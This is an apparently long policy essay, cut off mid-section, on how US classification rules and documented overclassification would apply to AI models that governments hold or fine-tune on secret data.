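# Overclassification and the Declassification of State-Held AI Models

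## State-held models and the American classification system

Declassification is the official decision that information a government has kept secret no longer needs protection. For most of its history, it has applied to cables, maps, photographs and other paper records. Since 2025 the United States has been running large AI models on its classified networks, and in 2026 its Defense Department was planning to train models on classified information. A state-held model is an AI model that a government owns, has had built, or controls, including a company's model installed on a government's classified network. If a government classifies such a model, can the model later be declassified?

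Nobody wrote the American secrecy rules with the declassification of AI models in mind. The officials who would have to apply them to models already struggle with documents. Inquiries since the 1950s, including a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan in the 1990s, have found that officials classify too much and release it too slowly. Other governments also hold models, but most of the evidence is American because the United States publishes more about its rules and their failures.

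### The parts of a model

Most of the models at issue are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers it uses to make these predictions, until the predictions are good. The weights are stored as an ordinary file. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further without asking its developers.

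Besides its weights, a model has training data, the code that trains and runs it, test results, and records of use, meaning the questions people typed and the answers they got. An agency could keep any one of these secret and release the others, because each reveals different information. Companies often publish a model's weights and withhold the training data. Releasing a score on a public mathematics exam harms nobody, but a country could learn how well its submarines can hide from a model's score for detecting them in sonar recordings. An agency might classify that score even if the model were on sale to everyone. Records of use can be the most sensitive, since a question about a particular building shows that somebody is interested in it.

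The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of military AI contracts, which the outlet got by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Government reviewers had blacked out much of the text, including an entire section headed "System Oversight" in a February 2026 amendment to the contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The government thus withheld the terms on which the military supervised OpenAI's models, even though anyone can pay to use them.

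### How information becomes secret

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets three levels of secrecy based on the harm to national security that an unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause": damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The order has no scale for telling one degree of harm from the next, so officials must use their judgement. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified, but the order gives nobody a right to enforce this rule in court. A leak does not undo a classification. If a thief posted a classified model's weights online, the weights would remain classified until an official decided otherwise.

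Information first becomes classified when an official with delegated authority decides that it meets the order's standard, a step called original classification. Few people hold that authority. Their number in the Defense Department is in the hundreds, according to an August 2026 department notice to industry reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). Everyone else with a security clearance practises derivative classification, which means that an analyst who quotes, paraphrases or summarises a classified report must carry its marking over to the new document. To keep markings consistent, agencies write guides that list what is classified in a programme, at what level and for how long. A guide for a radar might make the radar's existence public, its range Secret and its weaknesses Top Secret.

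The department's own leaders think this process works poorly. The August notice blamed outdated software for high error rates and frequent over-classification. On 5 October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Air Force's AI-based Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), to start within six months. If the pilot succeeds, Lawrence reported, ACME is to become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. That wording could describe a database of human decisions or a system that makes the decisions. In either case, an AI-based system may provide the guidance on whether a future model is classified.

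To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a reason to know that particular information. The most sensitive programmes also require formal admission to a compartment, a closed list of people whom an agency has approved for one body of secrets, so two analysts with Top Secret clearances may each be barred from the other's files.

Compartments are hard to apply to a language model because training blends all its data into one set of numerical weights. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised this problem in a press interview summarised in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. If a whole department shares one model trained on secrets, he said, staff may get answers that draw on material they have no clearance to see. A small industry already sells products to address a milder form of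 the problem, in which the model only looks things up in secret files. Nicolas Chaillan, founder of one such firm, put the market at about $2 billion in an interview with Fortune (2026). Filtering a search by the user's clearance is fairly simple because each file has a marking, but a trained model's weights have no such markings.

### Two legal bases

Presidents set most American secrecy rules by executive order. Roosevelt's 1940 order cited a 1938 statute, but later presidents have also relied on their constitutional powers, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* traces through the orders of Eisenhower in 1953, George W. Bush in 2003 and Obama in 2009. Congress plays a large part in protecting secrets, but the executive branch mostly determines what is classified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information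 by Congress* (2026). A president could therefore loosen or tighten the rules for classified models by signing a new order.

Nuclear secrets are the exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has formally removed from that category. New information of this kind is secret from the moment somebody works it out, without an official having to classify it, so lawyers call it "born secret". A president cannot repeal the Act by order, and Restricted Data has its own release process. A model trained on both Restricted Data and other classified information falls under both bodies of law.

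Executive Order 13526 very probably remains in force in December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. PolicyRisk's legal explainer, *Espionage Act & Classified Information* (2026), named it as the current order in May. In November the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB), which advises the President but cannot declassify anything, held a closed meeting. Its public notice, *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (2026), lists requests from Congress and a briefing on ACME among the topics and does not mention a new order. A replacement would probably have dominated the meeting, but the notice is only a few sentences long and may have omitted it.

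### Models already on classified networks

The best-documented installation is at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement with OpenAI to install the company's newest reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor chips. The laboratory would then move Venado to a classified network and share it with the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model was running there. It listed studies of how plutonium ages and of safeguards against biological threats among the machine's uses.

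Running o3 on Venado's own processors required putting the model's weights on the machine. OpenAI sold access to o3 over the internet and kept the weights to itself, so the installation put a copy of one of the company's most valuable trade secrets on one of the government's most closely guarded networks. The company and the government now had separate reasons to keep the same file secret. Questions about plutonium may also contain Restricted Data, in which case the Atomic Energy Act would cover the records of use on Venado, even though the model came from a commercial supplier.

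The Pentagon's route was more public and much more contentious. In July 2025 the department signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude was also used on classified networks as part of Maven, a military data system from Palantir. When the department sought wider classified use in early 2026, Anthropic insisted on contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department refused, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and turned to its competitors.

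On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks, and added Oracle a few hours later. The official statement, the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It covers networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 handles Secret data and that Level 7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. Some of the eight companies had not finished negotiating their contracts, and the department gave neither payments nor dates for the models' arrival, so the announcement is better evidence of what the department intended than of what was running that spring.

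In September, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of its classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Models can evidently be removed from secret networks, and quickly when the customer and supplier fall out. But replacing a supplier requires no declassification, and Anthropic had its own copy of Claude throughout.

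### The plan to train on secrets

In all these installations, a model answering a question about a secret document receives the document as input, and its weights don't change. The session logs may be full of secrets even though the weights contain none.

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing going past that limit. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in a data centre accredited for classified projects, producing a separate military version. The department would first test how well the method worked on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. It would still own the secret data, which company staff would see only in rare cases and with a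 clearance. Earlier contracts had covered only older image-analysis models and data already on the commercial market.

Neither The Decoder nor Engadget gives a starting date or identifies who would own the weights produced by the training. Ownership matters a great deal for release. The weights would be the company's property, modified by government data, and either side could argue that it owned the result. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* finds that the department has pursued conflicting strategies for acquiring intellectual property in military AI.

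Later documents confirm that the Pentagon has wanted its own models, but not whether it has trained one on secret data. Contract papers that came out in September included a version of OpenAI's agreement that called for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI and the Pentagon both maintain that this was a draft and that the final contract has no such clause. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Making a model refuse less often would normally require altering its weights, so even a request like this, which involves no secret data, could leave the government holding a version that exists nowhere else.

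The May announcement describes how models will enter the classified networks. It has nothing on how an altered one might leave.

### Three cases

How much there is to declassify depends on where the model came from, and three cases cover the ground.

A **public model on a secret network** is one that people outside government can already use, such as o3 on Venado. Some suppliers also publish their models' weights, and Michael said in May that the department was bringing in open-source models alongside proprietary ones. If the copy on the secret network is identical to one that anybody can download, keeping it secret protects nothing in the weights. Security staff will still treat the disk that holds it as secret because the disk has been attached to a secret system, but they can throw the disk away and download the model again. Some models don't fit this category neatly. Breaking Defense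 noted that in May the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model not yet released to the public.

A **fine-tuned model** is a company's model that has been trained further on a smaller body of secret material, which changes its weights. The March plan envisages this kind of model. The company keeps the original, and the state holds the altered copy, which may retain passages from the secret reports.

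A **state-built model** is one that a government trains from scratch, either itself or through a contractor. There may be no copy anywhere else. If the government never releases it, the public has no original to use instead, and researchers may not learn that it exists.

| | Public model on a secret network | Fine-tuned model | State-built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same as the company's own copy | Altered copy, inside only | Possibly the only copy |
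| Training data | The company's | The company's, plus secret material | The state's choice, perhaps largely secret |
| Code | Mostly the company's | The company's, plus the agency's training scripts | The state's or its contractor's |
| Test results | General scores outside, scores on secret tasks inside | Mostly inside | Inside |
| Records of use | Inside | Inside | Inside |

The fine-tuned model is the difficult case. Suppose that a company licenses a model with 100 billion parameters, or weights, to a defence agency. In 2026 the agency fine-tunes it on 2 gigabytes of secret reports from three agencies, one of which has supplied some Restricted Data. This invented case is the example model. At two or three thousand characters a page, the reports come to between 650,000 and a million pages. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the numbers in the file but adds none, so the weights take up 200 gigabytes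 before and after, and the file's size does not show how much of the reports it has kept. The executive order and the Atomic Energy Act both apply to the training material, which contains secrets from three agencies. The company still has the original weights. Anyone who held both files could subtract one from the other and see which numbers the secret reports had changed, though not what the reports contained.

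## Why officials classify too much

The official who has to mark the example model will have learned to classify on documents. The fullest public study of how officials classify documents came from the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress created in 1994 and which reported in 1997. Only one earlier inquiry into secrecy had been created by an act of Congress, and it had finished forty years before. The chairman was Senator Moynihan, a Democrat from New York, and the vice chairman was Larry Combest, a Republican congressman from Texas. The twelve members listed in the Moynihan Commission's *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997) also included Jesse Helms, one of the most conservative senators of the time, and John Deutch, who ran the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for much of that period. Their recommendations were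 unanimous. They studied the rules for making and keeping secrets and how well agencies followed them, but did not cover covert action, the intelligence budget or particular secret operations.

### What the commission found

Moynihan's main idea was that secrecy is a form of government regulation. Most regulations govern how citizens behave, so agencies publish them. Secrecy governs what citizens may know, and Moynihan argued in the *Chairman's Foreword* that nobody tells them which facts are off limits. Since 1946 American law has let people question ordinary regulations and challenge them in court, but a historian cannot contest the classification of a report she has never heard of.

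The Moynihan Commission also found that officials classified by default. When its staff asked why certain briefing slides were secret, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials." An official is supposed to ask whether the information belongs to a category that may be secret, such as weapons systems, and whether its disclosure would do damage. According to the commission's *Rethinking Classification*, officials often treated these as one question and classified everything in the category. One intelligence agency stamped a memo "Confidential" because the person who signed it was working under cover. The memo invited employees' relatives to a "family day" and would have been unclassified without the name.

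Its third finding was that the government would protect real secrets better if it had fewer of them. People who see trivial papers stamped Secret stop taking the stamp seriously, and a Defense Department committee complained of this casual attitude as early as 1956. The argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on what officials told the inquiries and on how often secrets leaked. Comparing agencies that have many secrets with agencies that have few would give stronger evidence.

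About two million federal officials and another million people in industry could mark information as classified, according to the Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*. Nearly all of them did so derivatively. Fewer than 5,400 people held original authority in 1995, down from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s, and they accounted for only 6% of classification actions, each of which is a decision to mark one document. Earlier reformers had concentrated on cutting the number of original classifiers and succeeded, but derivative classifiers accounted for the other 94% of actions.

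Agencies reported about 3.6 million classification actions in 1995, nearly 400,000 of them Top Secret. Moynihan asked whether the government could really have created 400,000 secrets in one year that would each cause "exceptionally grave damage" if disclosed. The question was a little unfair, because only 21,871 of the Top Secret actions were original decisions, and the rest were mostly documents that repeated something already secret. Still, 21,871 is a lot of new Top Secret decisions for a year of peace.

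The costs were harder to establish. Agencies reported spending about $2.7 billion on protecting classified information in 1995, not counting the CIA, which kept its figure secret. A survey of 23 companies suggested that industry spent another $2.9 billion, but an industry association had put its members' costs at $13.8 billion six years earlier, so neither industry estimate is very reliable. By 2016 the annual cost had passed $16 billion, according to *Testimony of Thomas Blanton* (2016), given to a House committee. Blanton directs the National Security Archive, a private research group that obtains and publishes declassified records.

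### The proposed law and its fate

The commission's chief recommendation was a short statute. It would have allowed classification only where there was a demonstrable need, and required officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the need for protection. Classification would have lapsed after ten years unless an agency recertified it on the basis of current risks. After 30 years, agencies would have had to release everything unless they could show that release would harm a person or an ongoing activity.

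An executive order could have put several of these ideas into effect, but the Moynihan Commission wanted a law because orders did not last. Since the early 1950s, almost every change of party in the White House had brought a new order, and some officials who disliked one waited for the next. Agencies never fully carried out President Carter's declassification rules before President Reagan cut them back. President Clinton's 1995 order abolished a marking that let agencies postpone declassification indefinitely, but more than a year later, nearly every National Security Agency report that the commission examined still had that marking. The agency had put off changing its computer systems because it expected the rules to change again.

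The commission also asked for a national declassification centre and an independent office able to make agencies comply. It also wanted the head of the CIA to issue a directive narrowing the protection of intelligence "sources and methods", a phrase agencies were using to withhold almost anything an intelligence service had collected, including newspapers.

Commissioners Moynihan, Helms, Combest and Lee Hamilton took the proposals to a Senate committee in May 1997 (Moynihan, 1997, *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan*). Congress never passed the statute, and the CIA directive never appeared. The declassification centre opened about a decade later, by Blanton's account, though agencies kept control of their own secrets, as the commission had proposed.

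Others have since proposed a law. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) calls on Congress to order a task force to define "damage to the national security". A bipartisan 2024 bill, the Classification Reform for Transparency Act, contained a similar provision. Harper also proposes fining the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, paying staff who successfully challenge a marking, and making each agency spend the equivalent of 10% of its secrecy costs on declassification. Based on Blanton's figure for 2016, that spending would total about $1.6 billion a year.

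### Why a careful official overclassifies

Suppose an analyst writing a memo is unsure whether one paragraph is secret. If the analyst wrongly leaves it unmarked, they may be reprimanded, lose their clearance and therefore their career, or be prosecuted. If they mark it Secret for no good reason, almost certainly nothing will happen to them. The unnecessary marking instead burdens colleagues who cannot read the memo, whoever must review it decades later, and the public. Since the analyst risks almost nothing by marking the paragraph, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is secret is enough reason to mark it.

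The best evidence on penalties is the *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) from CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, who are the watchdogs inside each agency. The report covers reviews at 13 agencies in 2013 and 2016. No inspector general reported that an agency had punished anyone for a bad classification decision, and none found a reward for a good one, although a 2010 law allows cash awards. Staff may challenge a marking they think is wrong. Of the 1,988 Defense Department classifiers surveyed for the 2016 review, 83% knew that the department encouraged this, but only 135 (about 7%) said they had ever done it.

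Senior officials face weaker penalties for disclosure, and many of their leaks go unpunished. The Moynihan Commission suspected that, as a result, managers lower down who think the sanctions for leaking are ineffective may try to compensate by classifying more and vetting people more strictly.

Copying then spreads overclassification from one document to the next. In a sample of State Department papers, inspectors found a telegram whose author had carried over the markings of an earlier telegram, though the new text contained nothing classified. The author had skipped the mandatory training. Even when everyone follows the rules, copying can raise the classification level, and nothing in the process lowers it again. At the Transportation Department, a paragraph that drew on a Confidential source and a Secret one had to be marked Secret as a whole. CIGIE pointed out that a later writer who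 took only the Confidential part would probably mark it Secret too.

Classification guides are meant to prevent such errors, but many are poor. An error in a guide matters far more than an error in a memo because everyone who uses the guide repeats it. In the 1990s the Defense Department had more than 2,000 guides. Across the government, some guides ran to hundreds of pages, some contradicted others, and some classified information anyone could read in a library. Inspectors later examined 472 guides from five agencies and found that most guides at four of the agencies lacked required elements, such as how to challenge a marking. In 2022 the Defense Department's inspector general was still warning that inaccurate or incomplete guides raised the risk of both too much and too little classification, as reported in Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022).

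All of this could happen even if nobody in an agency wanted to hide anything, but Moynihan thought many officials did, because a secret gives its owner something to trade. His main example was VENONA, the Army project that began breaking Soviet spies' messages in the 1940s. The Army shared the results with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which kept most of them in its director's vault. The CIA learned of the project only in 1952, and President Truman may never have been told. The Soviet Union had known since 1948 from a spy among the Army's own cipher clerks.

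It is unclear how often officials classify documents to hide wrongdoing or avoid embarrassment. Senator John Kerry, who had reviewed thousands of classified papers on missing servicemen, said in 1993 that most had been kept secret to conceal embarrassing political information. The DoD Inspector General found some overclassified documents in 2013 but did not believe that any concealed wrongdoing or spared anyone embarrassment. Neither statement settles the question, because Kerry's papers came from one unusually bitter controversy and an inspector can seldom tell from a document why someone classified it.

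### Later inquiries, and the end of the count

The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the critics a new argument when it concluded that overclassification had made it harder for agencies to share what they knew. Its chairman, Tom Kean, said three quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. Congress responded with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which ordered the inspectors' reviews. Courthouse News noted that the Act mentioned public access only in passing and was mostly about getting agencies to share information with one another. Officials can do that by showing secrets to more people with clearances, without releasing anything to the public.

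*Transforming the Security Classification System*, a 2012 report by the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB), repeats much of Moynihan's diagnosis. It attributes overclassification to marking by rote and a culture that tries to avoid risk instead of managing it. The board proposed reducing the number of classification levels from three to two and creating a "safe harbor" to protect staff who follow the rules and, when unsure, decide not to classify. The safe harbor would reduce the risk an analyst takes by leaving a paragraph unmarked.

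The board also described volume as a new difficulty, because agencies were creating petabytes of classified data a year. It equated one petabyte with about 1.2 trillion pages, but its own figure of 112 million pages per terabyte gives roughly 112 billion, so the larger number seems to be too high by a factor of ten. Even the smaller number is almost 90 times the 1.27 billion pages the government had declassified in the previous 17 years.

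One of the board's remedies was to test artificial intelligence as an aid to classification, which the Defense Department's ACME pilot is now doing. In the 1990s, the Moynihan Commission looked at much simpler software. It doubted programs that decided for the official and preferred those that guided the official through the steps. National Security Council staff had to certify whether an internal email needed classifying before they could send it, and a former official thought this had helped reduce secrecy there. A newer tool trained on decades of past markings may learn to overclassify as people do.

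Nobody now knows how much the government classifies. The last year with government-wide figures is 2017, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that oversees classification, reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. That is about 840 derivative decisions for every original one. According to Harper, ISOO then stopped publishing the counts because the agencies' data were poor and inconsistent.

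The counts had long been unreliable. *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how parts of the Defense Department disagreed about which documents to count, which units to include and for how long. The figures for 1995 and 2017 therefore do not establish that classification grew thirteenfold. Bad figures could at least be corrected, but ISOO has since given up on them, so a president who ordered agencies to classify less would have no total to show whether they had done so.

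### Guesses and samples

People who have worked with secrets give very different estimates of how many are unnecessary. Steven Garfinkel, then ISOO's director, told the commission in 1996 that between 5% and 10% were, "at most". Rodney McDaniel, who had been executive secretary of Reagan's National Security Council, thought that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. A senior Pentagon security official told Congress in 2004 that perhaps half of the department's information was overclassified, but that figure included documents that should have been marked Secret instead of Top Secret, so it doesn't measure how much could be made public.

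Auditors who sampled documents mostly found less overclassification. The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* describes one such audit, of records that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives. The Center for Effective Government summarised another, GAO's review of the Energy Department.

| Documents checked | Sample | Result | Reported by |
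|---|---|---|---|
| Several agencies, by ISOO, 1992 | Nearly 11,000 | 1.5% wrongly classified, 1.7% questionable | Moynihan Commission |
| Energy Department, by its own staff, 2000–2005 | 12,000 | 20 misclassified (0.2%) | Center for Effective Government |
| Five offices under the Defense Secretary, by GAO, 2006 | 111 | 29 questionable (26%) | GAO |
| Records withdrawn at the National Archives, by ISOO, 2006 | A sample | 24% clearly inappropriate, 12% questionable | FAS |
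| Defense Department, by its inspector general, 2013 | 220 | 23 misclassified or overclassified (10%) | CIGIE |
| State Department, by its inspector general, 2013 | 34 | 1 overclassified (3%) | CIGIE |
| US Agency for International Development, by its inspector general | 21 | None overclassified | CIGIE |
| Energy Department, by its inspector general, 2016 | 232 | 17 major errors, such as overclassification (7%) | CIGIE |

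Some of these samples are very small. If one document in eight at an agency were overclassified, a random sample of 21 would still contain none about 6% of the time. GAO did not choose its 111 documents at random and warned against generalising from them. The two results for the Energy Department, 0.2% and 7%, suggest that the rate depends on who does the checking, although the inspector general's "major errors" also included wrong instructions on when to declassify. Even so, none of these audits found a rate near 75% or 90%.

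The most likely explanation is that the auditors and the insiders were asking different questions. Overclassification has no generally accepted definition, as FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* observes, so inspectors mostly check whether staff followed the procedure. The family-day memo would probably have passed, because it named somebody under cover. Kean and McDaniel were asking whether the secrecy did any good, and even experts contradict themselves on that question. Blanton showed the House committee two copies of one White House email that the same experienced reviewer had censored little more than a week apart. The reviewer had blacked out the middle of one and the top and bottom of the other, so together they revealed the whole text.

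The audits all show that documents are marked carelessly. GAO found marking errors in more than four-fifths of the documents it reviewed, and a quarter had improper declassification instructions. A document without a valid declassification date tends to stay classified by default, even if the original decision to classify it was sound.

### The case for caution

Defenders of the system can fairly object that Kean's and McDaniel's figures are impressions rather than measurements. The Moynihan Commission thought it might be futile to try to quantify overclassification precisely. Kean was an outsider reading about one subject after a disaster, when the value of sharing information was more obvious than the value of having protected it.

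The best statement of their case came from inside the commission. Larry Combest signed the report and agreed that agencies classify too much, but he wrote in the *Vice Chairman's Foreword* that if the system had to err, he wanted it to err towards secrecy. A reviewer reads one document at a time, while a hostile intelligence service can read thousands of released documents and work out from the pattern how American agencies gather information and perhaps who gave it to them. Informants may die as a result. Combest also doubted that mass declassification justified taking money and specialists from intelligence work, and preferred to release papers of historical or political importance first.

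Officials have also kept some secrets when it mattered. The Moynihan Commission cited Second World War codebreaking, Lockheed's spy planes and the talks before President Nixon's 1972 visit to China. It could not list most of the later wartime successes because they were still classified. Outsiders therefore seldom hear about the secrets that worked, though they do hear about foolish ones after release.

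I find Combest's point about patterns the hardest to answer, but it would justify classifying almost anything, because almost any document could complete some pattern. The argument is strongest for large releases of related papers about people and methods, and much weaker for a memo about a family day.

### Which causes apply to AI models

Models should in some respects be easier to classify sensibly than documents, because an agency may have only a few of them. Many mistakes with documents happen because three million people are marking millions of papers in a hurry. A senior official with time to think and a duty to explain the result could decide how to classify an expensive model. There is also no backlog of model weights like the backlog of old paper, which stood at more than 1.5 billion pages over 25 years old when the commission reported.

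The penalties, however, favor secrecy. An official who wrongly releases a memo exposes only that memo, but one who wrongly releases the example model may expose passages from any of the secret reports used to train it. Anyone who can extract those passages from the weights can read them, and the official cannot recall the copies. Nobody can fix the problem by deleting a name, as whoever wrote the family-day memo could have done. Officials still face no penalty for keeping the model secret, so they have a stronger incentive to be cautious than they did with paper.

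Staff used to derivative classification mark a whole paragraph at the level of its most sensitive source. Since the example model learned from Secret reports, they will be inclined to mark the whole file Secret too. They can do this without answering the technical question of whether the weights reveal anything in the reports. Existing classification guides may not help much, since a file of numbers does not state facts in a form that a clerk can look up.

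Keeping a model secret may give an agency more power than keeping documents secret did. The FBI could exploit what it knew from VENONA, but an agency can also put a capable model to work every day. If it shares the model, it loses an advantage over its rivals in Washington as well as over foreign governments. The agency could request secrecy to protect either advantage, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

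Auditors also cannot assess the classification of models the way they assessed the classification of documents. A 10% error rate among 220 documents is evidence of how well a department marks its documents. A single model gives no error rate, so somebody has to examine the decision to classify it on its merits, and the inspectors' reviews were better at checking procedure than merits.

The material around the weights still runs to millions of pages. The training reports are ordinary classified documents, with the usual marking errors. Every answer the model gives may also be a new derivative document, and Harper already wants agencies to count the "explosion" of derivative decisions that new technologies are producing on classified networks. If 5,000 people at the agency each asked the example model 20 questions on each of 250 working days, they would get 25 million answers a year, about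 half the number of derivative decisions that the whole government reported in 2017. If the system marks each answer with the model's own classification level, a single cautious decision about the weights will overclassify every harmless answer.

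## Deciding what about a model is secret, and for how long

Whoever first marks the example model as classified also sets the terms for releasing it. The Moynihan Commission wanted agencies to manage secret information over its life cycle, asking at each stage whether it still needed protection, whether the public's right to know outweighed that need, and what protecting or releasing it would cost. It found that agencies often decided how to mark documents without considering the people who would later have to review them.

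A model could get a classification marking without anyone really deciding that it should have one. The Code of Federal Regulations requires contractors who "generate in new form" information that is already classified to mark the result to match its source. An engineer who has fine-tuned a model on Secret reports could reasonably read that as an instruction to mark the weights Secret. The marking would carry over a level and a declassification date, but the Code's *Identification and Markings* tells derivative classifiers not to carry over the reason for classification, so a reviewer in 2040 would have to guess what information the marking was meant to protect.

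Alternatively, an official with original classification authority can decide, part by part, what about the model is secret. The Defense Department teaches these officials a six-step process, and its *OCA Desktop Reference* defines original classification as a decision that "particular information" needs protection. Under that definition, "the model" is too vague to classify.

### The four tests

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows original classification only if it meets four conditions. An official with original classification authority must make the decision. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must also fall under a subject listed in the order. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do.

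The example model's altered weights easily pass the test of control. The company may claim to own them, but the agency produced them and holds the only copy. The order gives no official the power to classify the company's original weights, however capable the model is, because they contain nothing from the government and sit on the company's own servers. In 2026 officials worried about Anthropic's model Mythos because it could rapidly find vulnerabilities across computer networks. Anthropic still chose who could use it, and was extending access to about 150 more organisations, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The administration only encouraged developers to submit powerful new models for a 30-day review before release.

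The list of subjects that can be classified is so broad that almost any model useful to a defence agency would fit at least one. Its eight entries include weapons systems, intelligence methods, the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The Moynihan Commission suggested adding thresholds, so that information about foreign relations, for example, would qualify only if disclosure would impair those relations. A similar threshold for models might let an agency classify a model's ability only if no public model had it.

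The decision therefore depends mostly on the damage test, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification*, an official need not write down the expected damage when classifying something, only be able to do so if somebody challenges the decision. The marking itself must give a reason, but a citation of the relevant entry in the order's list is enough. "Reason: 1.4(g)" covers both the capabilities and the vulnerabilities of a system. A capability is worth hiding only until rivals have it too, and a vulnerability until somebody fixes it or retires the system, so a later reviewer cannot tell from the citation alone when the reason has ended.

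The order bars officials from classifying information when they have significant doubt about the need to, and requires them to choose the lower level when they have significant doubt about which of two applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* records that President Clinton's 1995 order originally had the same rule about the need to classify. In 1997, the Moynihan Commission found that officials were still classifying by default.

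The rule fits models badly in any case, because the order has no instruction for cases where the secret reports clearly need protection but it is unclear whether the weights contain them. A cautious official will assume that the weights do, which is sensible until somebody has tested them but a poor basis for a marking that lasts 25 years.

### What an agency may not hide

Section 1.7 of the order forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of anything that does not need protection. Suppose the agency paid $50 million for the example model, which wrongly summarises one report in five. The agency could not lawfully classify that error rate to avoid embarrassment, but it could do so on the ground that an enemy who knew how the model failed would feed it misleading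 material. An official may have both motives, and the prohibition depends on the official's purpose, which an outsider can rarely prove.

The order's ban on classifying information to restrain competition matters more for models than it did for most documents. A supplier would welcome having its fine-tuning methods classified Secret, because rivals could not then study them. The order does not allow classification for that purpose, so the company has to rely on trade secret law and its contract.

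Basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security" must also stay unclassified. If the agency's engineers found a way to fine-tune any large model with less compute, the method would work as well on hospital records as on intelligence reports, and it should be open. A method that only helps a model recognise submarines would not qualify. Much AI research falls between these cases, because a general improvement also improves military models. An official could call that a clear relation to national security, and the rule's wording does not settle whether the official would be right.

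An agency can even classify information after someone has requested it, as long as it was never officially made public. The order then requires the agency to decide document by document, with its head, deputy head or senior official for secrecy personally taking part in or directing the decisions. If an agency tries to classify an awkward test report after a journalist requests it, a senior official must at least take responsibility.

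Finally, the order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. The Pentagon was worried about this by February 2024. Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led its task force on generative AI, was then preparing a classification guide for large language models, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024). The task force was also helping a team draft guidelines for the rest of the government. Lugo explained that scattered details can together reveal where a unit will be and when, and that a language model can combine them much faster than a person. He added that nobody could be sure whether the model's output was real.

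A model trained entirely on public text might produce a classified answer by connecting public facts. That is a reason to classify the answer, but a weak reason to classify the weights, at least if anyone can download a model that would make the same connection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an official with original classification authority must decide any case where a compilation reveals something existing guidance does not cover. A single department's models could produce more such cases in a week than those officials could read.

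### Four reasons for secrecy, and when each one ends

An agency might keep the example model secret because of what the model learned from the reports. This reason holds as long as the reports stay secret, unless tests show that the weights have memorised nothing that still matters.

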